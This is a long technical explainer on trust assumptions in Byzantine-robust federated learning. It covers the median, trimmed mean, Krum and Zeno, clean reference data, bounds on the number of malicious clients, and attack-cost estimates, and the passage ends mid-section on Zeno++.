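# Trust assumptions in robust aggregation: clean reference data and knowledge of honest updates

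## Federated learning, malicious clients and the two trust assumptions

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without the clients handing over their data. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for data such as typed messages and phone photos, which is private and often too large to collect. Google now uses it for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, and WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

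Because federated learning keeps clients' data private, the server's operator cannot check that an update came from honest training, and a malicious client can send any update it likes. Most defences replace the step that combines the updates with one that is harder to manipulate. Many also rely on something the operator has to take on trust, either a small set of clean data for judging updates or some knowledge about which updates are honest and how they are spread.

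### One round, and why averaging fails

Training runs in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives 500 to 10,000 as the typical number for models trained on phones. In each round, the server selects some clients and sends them the current parameters $w$. Client $i$ adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error on the client's own data, ends at $w_i$, and returns the update $g_i = w_i - w$. The server uses an aggregation rule to combine all the $g_i$ into a single vector $g$, and sets the new parameters to $w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

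In the original method, FedAvg, the aggregation rule is an average that weights each client by its number of training examples. This works well when everyone is honest. A single malicious client can break it completely, and the proof, from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, takes one line. Suppose the rule computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ with any non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and the attacker wants the result to be $U$. The attacker's client, number $n$, sends

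$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

and the sum comes out at exactly $U$. With four equally weighted clients, three of them honest and sending 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, an attacker who wants an average of −100 sends −403.

To hit a target exactly, an attacker must know what the other clients sent, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. They work in the Byzantine model, a worst case from distributed computing in which faulty machines may send anything and collude. Without that knowledge, an attacker can still wreck the model by sending something enormous. Reweighting the clients does not help unless the malicious client gets zero weight, which requires knowing which client is malicious. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that malicious messages of moderate size can also do significant damage and are hard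 to detect.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Three older rules are still the standard baselines. Yin and colleagues analysed two of them, the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which both treat each model parameter separately. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the median of the values the clients sent. The trimmed mean sorts those values, discards the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the rest.

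Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients. Three are honest and send 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and two are malicious and both send −10. The mean is −3.4, which has the wrong sign. The median is 0.9, close to the honest average of 1.0. A trimmed mean with $k = 2$ also gives 0.9, but with $k = 1$ one −10 remains and the result is −2.7. If one of the honest clients also turns malicious and sends −10, the median becomes −10, and no choice of $k$ gives the trimmed mean the right sign. This is why these rules need an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

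Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Its input $f$ is an upper bound on the number of malicious clients. For each update $V_i$, Krum finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. The update with the lowest total becomes the new $g$, and Krum discards the rest. Krum counts only near neighbours because two colluding clients could defeat a rule that picked the update closest to *all* the others. One would send a very distant vector to drag the group's centre away, and the other would send an update at that displaced centre.

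Krum's guarantee holds only if $n > 2f + 2$, so tolerating two malicious clients requires at least seven clients. The five-client example violates this condition. With $f = 2$, Krum scores each value by its distance to its single nearest neighbour. The two malicious values are identical, so their score is zero, and Krum returns −10 where the median returned 0.9. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, an extension that uses several updates instead of one, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

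### The bound on malicious clients

Krum takes $f$ directly. The trimmed mean takes it in disguise, since $k$ has to be at least the number of malicious clients. The median has no such setting, although it too fails without an honest majority. In a real system nobody knows the true number, and Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out what a wrong guess costs. They call a rule $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for every possible group $S$ of $n - f$ clients,

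$$\|\mathcal{A}(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2 .$$

The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average, and the right side is the group's spread multiplied by a constant $\kappa$. The inequality must hold for every group because any of them might be the honest one.

If the operator's guess $\hat f$ is below the true $f$, the error can be arbitrarily large, as in the trimmed mean with $k = 1$ above. If the guess is too high, the rule stays safe but becomes less accurate, because $\kappa$ is at least $\hat f/(n - f - \hat f)$. With 100 clients of which 10 are malicious, a correct guess gives a lower bound of 0.125, and a cautious guess of 40 raises it to 0.8. Setting the guess as high as possible therefore reduces accuracy, even when there is no attack.

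*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that when only some clients take part in each round, the bound on the share of malicious clients has to hold among those taking part, whatever the share in the whole population. Suppose 20% of a large population is malicious. If the server draws 10 clients at random each round, at least half of them will be malicious in about 3.3% of rounds, or roughly 16 times in 500 rounds. If it draws 50, the chance falls to about two in a million. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) therefore chooses the sample size and the bound together, so that the bound holds with high probability.

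### Attackers, clients and their data

An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse overall, while a backdoor attack tries to make it wrong only on inputs that the attacker chooses. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture. A successful untargeted attack visibly reduces accuracy, but a backdoor may go unnoticed, and defences built for untargeted attacks often miss it. In one experiment they describe, attackers who controlled 10% of the devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors. The attacker can poison the training data, for instance by swapping labels on a compromised phone, or alter the update directly. Direct alteration is at least as powerful, since the attacker can send any update that poisoned data would produce.

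It also matters who the clients are. Avent and colleagues distinguish two kinds of system. In a cross-silo system the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically 2 to 100 of them, and most take part in every round. In a cross-device system the clients are phones or other small devices. There may be as many as ten billion of them, with 50 to 5,000 in each round, and a given device will probably take part only once. One malicious phone among millions may be negligible, but one malicious hospital among four is a quarter of the system and can attack in every round. Krum offers no guarantee in that case, because tolerating even one malicious client ($f = 1$) requires at least five clients. But the operator of a cross-silo system can recognise each client across rounds and record its behaviour, which is usually impossible with phones.

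Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples amount to a random draw from the same pool, so that each client's training objective matches the overall one on average. They are non-IID when the distribution differs from client to client. McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as a defining feature of federated learning, because the data on a phone reflect one person's habits.

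Non-IID data hurt robust aggregation because honest updates stop resembling each other. Suppose the honest values in the five-client example are instead 3.0, 1.0 and −1.0, which still average 1.0, and the two malicious clients send −1.5. The malicious values don't stand out, because they are close to the honest −1.0. The median of the five values is now −1.0, which comes from an honest client but has the opposite sign to the honest average. The honest values are 20 times as spread out as before, and the median's error has also grown by a factor of 20, from 0.1 to 2.0. This is consistent with the inequality above, whose right-hand side grows with the honest spread. Robust rules can also discard honest updates as outliers when the data differ enough, which slows or spoils the training, as González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) observe in *ByzFL*.

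### Clean reference data

The rules so far compare updates only with each other. Under the first trust assumption, the server also has reference data, a set of examples that the operator has collected or vetted and assumes to be clean. The server can test how well the model performs on these examples after applying an update. It can also train on them and compare the clients' updates with its own, as in *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020). Papers call such data a root, validation or auxiliary dataset. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 50 papers, classifies defences partly by whether the server has a small auxiliary dataset.

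Cao and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier rules to the lack of a "root of trust", because from the server's perspective every client could be malicious. Reference data provide that root, and may also let the server withstand a malicious majority, which comparing clients with one another cannot do. Cao and colleagues report good results with fewer than 100 examples. But *FL-OA* (2026) describes the need for a clean dataset at the server as an obstacle to real-world use, and proposes that a third party hold the data and do the check instead.

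Clean reference data are hard to get partly because of the nature of federated learning. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), which assumes a small clean dataset for fine-tuning the model, suggests a size of 1% to 4% of the total training data, because an operator with much more could train a model without the clients. The data also have to resemble what the clients hold. McMahan and colleagues argued for federated learning because the available substitutes differ from clients' data. For example, people write differently in chat messages than on Wikipedia, and the photos on their phones differ from those on Flickr. Good reference data therefore tend to be hardest to get in the applications with the strongest case for federated learning.

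### The benign-update oracle

The second assumption is a benign-update oracle, a source of facts that only someone who knew which clients were honest could have (papers usually say "benign" for honest). It is easier to overlook than the first because it tends to appear as a parameter in an algorithm rather than a dataset that somebody has to collect. These oracles vary greatly in how much they assume.

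The mildest assumption is only a bound on the number of malicious clients, and nearly all defenses make some version of it. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that most clients are honest, but not that the server knows exactly how many are malicious. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) presents a filter that needs a bound $f < n/2$ and assumes nothing about how the honest updates are distributed. An operator can at least argue for such a bound from outside evidence, such as how carefully a consortium vets its members.

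A stronger oracle supplies the spread of the honest updates. The attraction is accuracy in large models. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, note that the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which in modern networks often exceeds a billion. Stronger rules avoid this growth. The most efficient of them find the direction in which the updates vary most, remove the ones lying too far out along it, and repeat. "Too far" is a threshold computed from the variance of the honest updates. That variance changes as training goes on, so obtaining it in advance means running the training on clean data first, and an operator may have neither the data nor the computing power. (Lee and colleagues propose a rule that does without the threshold.)

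The strongest assumption is an oracle that identifies the honest clients. It implies the other two, since anyone who knows which clients are honest can count the malicious ones and measure the spread of the honest updates. It also makes the problem trivial, because the server can average the honest clients' updates and drop the rest. Nobody would assume this openly, but a formula can depend on it implicitly. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) presents ClippedGossip, a method for training without a server that limits how far any neighbour can move a client's model. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) objects that the limit used in ClippedGossip's convergence proof depends on which neighbours are honest.

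### Attractive and hard to verify

When honest clients have different data, an unusual update may come from an attacker or from a hospital with unusual patients, and the updates alone may not show which. A capable attacker will make malicious updates harder to detect by matching the size and variance of honest ones. Both assumptions are appealing because they provide reliable outside information that could distinguish attackers from honest clients.

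The operator cannot check either assumption directly. Confirming that reference data resemble the clients' data would require looking at the clients' data, which federated learning keeps from the operator. An assumed spread can only be confirmed by measuring it over the honest updates, so the operator would already need to know which updates are honest. If the operator estimates the spread from all the updates instead, the attacker can influence the threshold. In the first five-client example, the standard deviation is about 0.08 for the honest values and about 5.4 for all five values.

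Both trust assumptions are easy to satisfy in simulation, which hides how difficult they are to satisfy in practice. A researcher who splits a public dataset among simulated clients and makes some of them malicious knows which clients are honest, can measure how much their updates vary, and can set aside a perfectly matched reference sample before training starts.

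## Deciding whether a system needs a trusted reference

Clean reference data take work to collect and are hard to verify, so the first decision is whether a system needs them. If malicious clients might make up half of the participants, the server needs some outside information, because no aggregation rule can succeed on the updates alone. If malicious clients are certain to be a minority, the need for reference data depends on the size of that minority and on how much the honest clients' data differ.

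### Two worlds with the same updates

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. Clients 1 to 5 behave like honest clients whose data favour the value −1, and clients 6 to 10 behave like honest clients whose data favour +1. If the first five are honest and the rest are impostors, the right answer is −1. If the roles are reversed, the right answer is +1.

The server receives the same ten updates in both worlds, so any rule that uses only the updates gives the same result $x$ in both. Its error is $|x+1|$ in the first world and $|x-1|$ in the second. These add up to at least 2, so the error is at least 1 in one of the worlds. If the two answers are −1,000 and +1,000, the error in one of the worlds is at least 1,000. A rule that makes random choices does no better, because its results follow the same distribution in both worlds. More rounds of training don't help either, since the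 impostors can keep imitating honest clients until training ends.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this result for attackers who can only supply false training data. It considers a weak guarantee, that the error is at most some constant $C$ times the largest disagreement between honest clients. In each of the two worlds the honest clients agree completely, so the error would have to be practically zero, which is unachievable for any choice of $C$. Since the impostors need only false data, checking that every client had carried out its computations correctly would not help the server.

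The argument fails if the server knows something that is more likely in one world than in the other. A few clean examples that favour −1 would be enough, as would knowing that client 3 is honest.

### Why an honest majority may not be enough

With an honest majority, the honest and malicious groups can't be the same size, but non-IID data still make them somewhat hard to tell apart, because an unusual update may be honest. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) shows that this ambiguity leads to a minimum error that no amount of computation removes. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that with $F$ malicious clients out of $N$, the constant $C$ must be at least $F/(N-F)$. If 20 clients out of 100 are malicious, no rule can guarantee an error below a quarter of the largest disagreement between honest clients.

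The share of malicious clients at which all guarantees fail can itself be well below half. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe the differences between honest clients with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2 \|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is the training error on client $i$'s data, $L_H$ is the average over honest clients, and the gradient $\nabla$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest. $G$ measures the disagreement that remains even at the best model, and $B$ measures how quickly disagreement can grow away from it. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep the error bounded unless

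$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2},$$

where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. When $B = 0$ the limit is the familiar half. It falls to a third when $B^2 = 1$ and to a fifth when $B^2 = 3$.

Their proof again uses two worlds. One group of $f$ clients strongly favours one answer, and another group of $f$ clients strongly favours a different one. The remaining clients are honest in both worlds, but their training error is so flat that it barely differs between the two answers, so the server can't use it to tell which group is malicious. A larger $B$ allows this error to be flatter, which lets the two answers lie further apart.

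Below the limit, the unavoidable error is proportional to $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$. With 100 clients and $B^2 = 2$, doubling the number of malicious clients from 10 to 20 makes this error six times as large. However, an operator cannot easily determine the limit for a given system, because $B$ is as hard to verify as the spread of the honest updates.

### Combining a few clean examples with many untrusted updates

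Reference data can break the tie even when there is too little of it to train a good model. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) calls this setting the semi-verified model. The learner has a large set of points, of which only a fraction $\alpha$ come from the distribution of interest and the rest are arbitrary, plus a few points verified to come from that distribution.

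The two camps described earlier are at −1 and +1. If a clean example gives the right answer plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single example lands nearer the correct camp about 98% of the time, and the average of four almost always does. Used as the estimate itself, the average of four would still typically be off by about 0.25. But the clean examples only have to pick the right camp, because the many updates in that camp then make the estimate precise. Charikar and colleagues show that the number of verified points needed to choose among $m$ candidate answers grows only with $\log m$. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that choosing among candidates can work with far fewer trusted points than parameters, although the candidates that earlier algorithms produced were not very accurate.

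Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2026), skip the list of candidates and combine the two sources directly. In each round the server does the following:

1. It discards extremely long updates, a step that mainly simplifies the proof.
2. It finds the directions in which the remaining updates vary most. If at least $p$ directions have a variance above a threshold $\lambda_c$, it scores each update by its distance from the mean along the top $p$ directions, rescaled by the variance there. It removes updates at random, with a probability proportional to the score, and repeats the step.
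3. Once fewer than $p$ directions exceed the threshold, it uses the reference update $X_0$ along the top $p$ directions and the mean $\mu(S)$ of the surviving updates along all the others.

If $P$ is the projection onto the top $p$ directions, the result is $\hat\mu = PX_0 + (I-P)\mu(S)$. This can work in a large model because the attackers can only dispute a few directions at once. If 20% of clients are honest, the others can form four false groups of the same size, and the centres of the five groups span at most four dimensions, however many parameters the model has. The reference update only needs to be accurate in those few dimensions.

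The expected squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\mu - \mu^*\|^2 \;\le\; 3p \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{N_A} + 7.5 \cdot \frac{\lambda_c}{\alpha} + \delta_m ,$$

where $\mu^*$ is the true gradient, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of one example's gradient in any direction, $N_A$ is the number of clean examples, and $\delta_m$ is negligible when there are many clients. The first term is the error of the reference update in the $p$ directions where the server relies on it. The second covers the damage that attackers can still do elsewhere. The theorem requires $p > 8/\alpha$ and

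$$\lambda_c > \frac{32\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{2d}{\alpha m}\right),$$

for $m$ clients with $n$ examples each and a model with $d$ parameters. If $m$ is at least of the order of $d/\alpha$, suitable settings bring the error down to the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha N_A}} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\alpha n}} \, .$$

This rate does not depend on the number of parameters $d$, whereas the error of older methods such as Zeno, which scores updates using reference data, grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Increasing the reference set from 50 to 200 clean examples halves the first term. Once the reference set is as large as one client's dataset, though, even unlimited clean data could at best halve the total. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for small reference sets, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The rate is somewhat worse if the attacker can choose which clients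 to corrupt after seeing their updates.

These guarantees depend on strong conditions. The reference data and all honest clients' data must come from the same distribution, which rules out non-IID data. The threshold $\lambda_c$ depends on $\sigma^2$, so the method needs a benign-update oracle for the honest spread as well as reference data. The attacker must also not know the reference data. Zhao and Wan (2023), in an earlier paper with the same title, show that an attacker who knows it and controls half the clients can replace each of those clients' updates with its mirror image around the reference update. This creates two matching groups of updates at equal distances from the reference, which then can't be used to tell which group is honest.

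### The test on MNIST

Zhao and Wan tried their version on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They kept 50 images as reference data and divided the rest among 500 clients, of which 350 were malicious in one experiment and 150 in the other. They compared their method with Zeno and a filter that keeps the updates closest to the reference update, and gave both the exact number of malicious clients. With 350 malicious clients, the distance filter failed to pick up the correct gradient in the first ten rounds and stayed well behind. Zeno did much better, and their method did best. With 150, their method still led, but by less. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 400 and 100 malicious clients and found the same pattern, though Zhao and Wan's method had only a slight advantage with 100.

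The theory does not explain this success. The network in the test has about 25,000 parameters, so with 80% of clients malicious, $d/\alpha$ is about 127,000, far more than the 500 clients in the test. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that their bound is weak when parameters far outnumber clients. A simpler regression experiment by Liu and colleagues fits the theory better. With 80% of clients malicious, the new method performed as well as the older ones at 20 parameters, better at 50 and clearly better at 100.

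The attacks were also easy for a defence with reference data to handle. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, malicious clients used one of two non-adaptive attacks, sending either random noise or their honest update with the sign flipped. Sign flipping by 400 clients creates a large group of false updates, but even a crude reference update is usually enough to distinguish a direction from its opposite.

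Both papers left out the median, Krum and other rules that rely on an honest majority, on the grounds that comparing them would be unfair. That comparison would have been the most useful one for an operator deciding whether to collect reference data, because those rules might have done well enough without such data in the runs with 100 or 150 malicious clients.

### How many clients are likely to be malicious

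Khan and colleagues note that experiments on defences commonly make 20% of the clients malicious. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that such shares are unrealistic for systems that run on phones. Two of its four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. Buying enough phones to control a quarter of those installations would cost more than $6 billion, at the paper's figure of about $25 per phone. Hijacking existing phones requires evading anti-malware services, and anyone who managed it at scale could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could reach a large share of devices but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

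Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate a practical maximum of 0.1% of clients for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01% for attackers who take over devices and alter updates. These figures are judgements based on earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not counts of malicious clients in real systems.

At 0.1%, a server that samples 100 clients per round will draw at least one malicious client with probability

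$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%,$$

or in about 48 of 500 rounds. It will draw two or more in about 0.5% of rounds, and the chance of drawing 50 or more is around $10^{-121}$. In such a system a malicious majority is not a practical concern. The server still needs some protection, because one unlimited update can ruin an average, but that protection doesn't require reference data.

The experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues mostly support this. Under plain averaging, accuracy on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients altered their updates directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging "highly robust" based on such results, but that description is too generous given a loss of ten percentage points. Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules such as norm bounding,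 which shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) also criticises the usual assumptions but settles on a higher range, 1% to 10%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues simulate 100 clients, sample 10 per round, and calculate that an attacker would have to compromise 71 clients to get at least four malicious ones in 99% of rounds. An attacker can do harm with far fewer. With 10 malicious clients, about 67% of rounds include at least one, but only about 0.07% include five or more.

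Despite its title, the study's attack results come from simulations, and the 1% to 10% range again rests on an argument about the cost of compromising devices. The published results cover only backdoor attacks on plain averaging. Several backdoors still worked well on image and text data, while their success on tabular data varied greatly by attack. The study also surveyed 14 real federated-learning platforms, of which only three list a robust rule such as Krum among their security guarantees. For most operators, then, the realistic first step is to replace plain averaging with any robust rule, before considering whether they need reference data.

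### Fake accounts and small consortia

These low percentages depend on each client being a real device that an attacker had to compromise. Shejwalkar and colleagues say they assume protection against fake accounts, and that an operator facing millions of them should fix this before deploying federated learning. Not every service has that protection. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's report that it removed around six billion fake accounts in 2019.

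In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) estimate what an attacker would pay for compromised and fake clients. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one device in 100 has the target app and real data on it. A hundred compromised clients would then cost $10,000, and a hundred fake ones $100. An attacker could therefore outnumber 1,000 honest clients with fake ones for about $1,000.

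Attackers may not need a majority. In an experiment with 1,000 real clients and the image dataset CIFAR10, Mozaffari and colleagues made 10% of all clients malicious and defended the server with norm bounding. An attack using only fake clients with no real data cost $112 and cut accuracy to 52.5%. A $500 attack compromised five real clients and used their images to generate data for 106 fake ones. It cut accuracy to 44.8%, close to the 41.7% from a $10,000 attack using only compromised clients. When 20% of clients were malicious and the server used the median, the attack combining compromised and fake clients cut accuracy to 11.5%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Both of these simple rules failed with far fewer than half of clients malicious. Reference data may not be the only remedy, since a better rule or stricter registration might also work. But an operator who lets anyone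 register and cannot tell real accounts from fake ones has no basis for assuming an honest majority and should plan for some trusted reference.

Small consortia can easily keep out fake members, but they have so few real ones that each makes up a large share of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks that alter updates unlikely among banks and hospitals, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. This is a reasonable argument that any one member is unlikely to be compromised, but a consortium of four loses its honest majority as soon as two are. If each member independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of this is about 1.4%. For a consortium of 20, the chance of losing the honest majority is about one in 90 million. Members that share a software supplier are not independent, so the true risk may be higher. Every member usually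 takes part in every round, so a consortium that has lost its honest majority cannot regain it by sampling different members in the next round.

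## Scoring updates by their loss on reference data

An operator who has reference data can test each update before accepting it. The server applies the update to a copy of the current model and measures how much this lowers the model's loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, on the reference data. The test requires a pass over the reference data for every update, and it assumes that an update that lowers the loss on the reference data also lowers it on the clients' data.

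### How Zeno ranks updates

The best-known version comes from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*. Zeno's clients send gradients, which point towards higher loss, so the server subtracts them. For a current model $x$, a step size $\gamma$ and a proposed update $u$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho \|u\|^2 ,$$

where $f_r$ is the average loss on $n_r$ reference examples. The first two terms give the fall in loss. The last is a small penalty on long updates, which do more harm if the score turns out to be wrong. In each round the server does the following:

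1. It waits for all $m$ updates and only then draws $n_r$ fresh reference examples.
2. It scores the updates and ranks them.
3. It discards the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the other $m - b$.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $x$, and its true loss is $x^2/2$. The model is at $x = 2$, where the gradient is 2, and the settings are $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.0005$. An honest update of 2 would move the model to 1.8 and lower the loss from 2 to 1.62, so after a penalty of 0.002 the update scores 0.378. A malicious client sends the reversed update, −2, which would move the model to 2.2 and raise the loss to 2.42. After the same penalty, that update scores −0.422. These scores stay the same however many clients send −2. With nine malicious clients and one honest one, the median is −2, but Zeno with $b = 9$ returns 2.

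Xie and colleagues describe Zeno as needing only one honest client. That is true only if the operator sets $b$ to at least the number of malicious clients, $q$. If 12 of 20 clients are malicious and $b$ is 10, the server averages ten updates when only eight honest ones exist, so at least two malicious updates get through however badly they score. Zeno therefore removes the need for an honest majority but not the need for a bound. Setting $b$ very high is safe but wasteful. The paper's bound on the remaining error contains the factor

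$$\frac{(b-q+1)(m-q)}{(m-b)^2},$$

which, with 20 clients and 8 of them malicious, is 0.083 at $b = 8$ and 0.94 at $b = 12$.

Even with a correct $b$, the average can include a malicious update if it scores well. The proof still holds because, for each $k$, the $k$-th best update overall scores at least as well as the $k$-th best honest one. A malicious update that is selected must therefore help about as much on the reference data as an honest update would have.

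### What the proof assumes about the reference data

If the reference data are biased, a good score on them is weak evidence that an update is good. Suppose the reference loss in the example is $(x-3)^2/2$, which is lowest at 3 instead of 0. At $x = 2$ the honest update scores about −0.22 and the reversed one about 0.18, so Zeno picks the attacker's update. At $x = 10$ it would still pick the honest one, because both losses fall in the same direction there. The order flips only when the model lies between the two minima. A server choosing between one honest and one reversed update each round would therefore make good progress at first and then get stuck near 3, and it could not detect the problem from its reference loss.

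Xie and colleagues rule this out with three assumptions:

- The reference loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss, meaning that it equals the true loss on average over random draws of the examples.
- The server draws new examples in every round, after the updates have arrived, so attackers can't tailor updates to them.
- If clients hold different data, the server knows the entire training dataset. Xie and colleagues have volunteer computing in mind, where a coordinator hands out pieces of a dataset that it already holds.

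A fixed set of 100 examples violates the second assumption and, in any realistic federated system, the third as well. The first can hold in the opening round if the 100 examples are a random sample of all the clients' data. After that, the server has chosen the model partly for its performance on those examples, so the loss on them tends to be lower than the true loss. Drawing a few of the 100 at random each round would make the next test harder to predict, but training would still favour models that do well on those 100.

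The proof also has a gap even when all three assumptions hold. In *Trial and Trust*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025) point out that the server uses the drawn examples to choose the new model, so the loss on those examples is no longer an unbiased estimate of the new model's true loss. The gap matters because Zeno's error bound doesn't depend on how noisy the reference loss is, and Xie and colleagues conclude from this that a single example is enough in theory.

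A variation on the worked example shows that the size of the sample matters. Suppose half of all examples have the loss $(x-3)^2/2$ and the other half $(x+3)^2/2$, which average to $x^2/2$ plus a constant. At $x = 2$, the server draws one example and chooses between the updates 2 and −2. Half the time it draws the first kind and picks the reversed update, which raises the true loss by 0.42. Otherwise it picks the honest update, which lowers the loss by 0.38. On average the true loss rises by 0.02, although the theorem guarantees a fall of about 0.18. With four fresh examples per round, the server picks the reversed update only when all four are of the first kind, which happens one time in 16. The loss then falls by 0.33 on average over all rounds, so a few examples can be enough.

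### The original Zeno experiments

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, 8 or 12 of them malicious, and only four reference examples per round. In one attack, malicious clients trained on wrong labels, replacing each label with 9 minus that label, and in the other, all of them sent the same reversed gradient. With 8 malicious clients and wrong labels, Zeno did about as well as Krum. With 12 it did much better than Krum, the median and plain averaging, and under the reversed gradients it was the only rule whose training didn't break down. One reference example per round also worked in practice.

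These tests favored Zeno in two ways. The server drew its reference examples from the right distribution and had access to the whole dataset even when clients held different data. The attacks were also weak. Plain averaging did well against 8 clients sending reversed gradients, because those gradients were no larger in norm than honest ones and the 12 honest clients outweighed them. No malicious client looked for an update that would score well and still do harm.

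### Measuring an update's effect on the aggregate

The server can also use the reference data to measure how each client changes the result of an ordinary robust rule. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proposed two filters that do this as defences against their own attacks. For each client, the server runs the aggregation rule with and without that client's model and compares the two results on the reference data. Error-based rejection compares the share of wrong predictions, and loss-based rejection compares the loss. The server removes the $c$ clients whose models raise the error or loss the most and aggregates the rest, where $c$ is again an assumed bound on the number of malicious clients.

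Fang and colleagues tested the filters on MNIST with a simple linear classifier and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The server had 100 reference examples drawn from the test set, as well as the number of malicious clients. The table gives the test error rates.

| Aggregation rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no filter | Error-based | Loss-based | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
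| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Loss-based rejection completely stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean but barely helped against the attack on Krum. The Krum attack makes the 20 malicious models nearly identical so that Krum will select one of them. If the server leaves one out to measure its effect, Krum selects another that is almost the same, so the measured effect of each malicious client is close to zero. This probably explains the weak result. Zeno doesn't have this weakness because it evaluates each update separately.

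Error-based rejection is also coarse when the reference set is small. With 100 examples, the error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, and removing one client out of 100 often changes no predictions. The loss reflects differences too small to change a prediction.

In three of the five rows, at least one of the two methods, loss-based or error-based rejection, left the error higher than no filter did. Fang and colleagues attribute such results to the removal of honest models. The filter removes 20 clients in every round whatever their scores, so for each malicious client it misses, it removes an honest one.

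### Zeno++ and updates that arrive one at a time

Zeno needs all the updates at once in order to rank them. In asynchronous training, the server changes the model as soon as any client responds, so it has nothing to rank. A malicious client can also send many updates in a row, which makes a bound on the number of malicious clients meaningless. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, adapted the score to this setting with four changes:

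- The server computes a gradient $v$ from its reference data and rescales each incoming update to the same length as $v$. The result is $g$.
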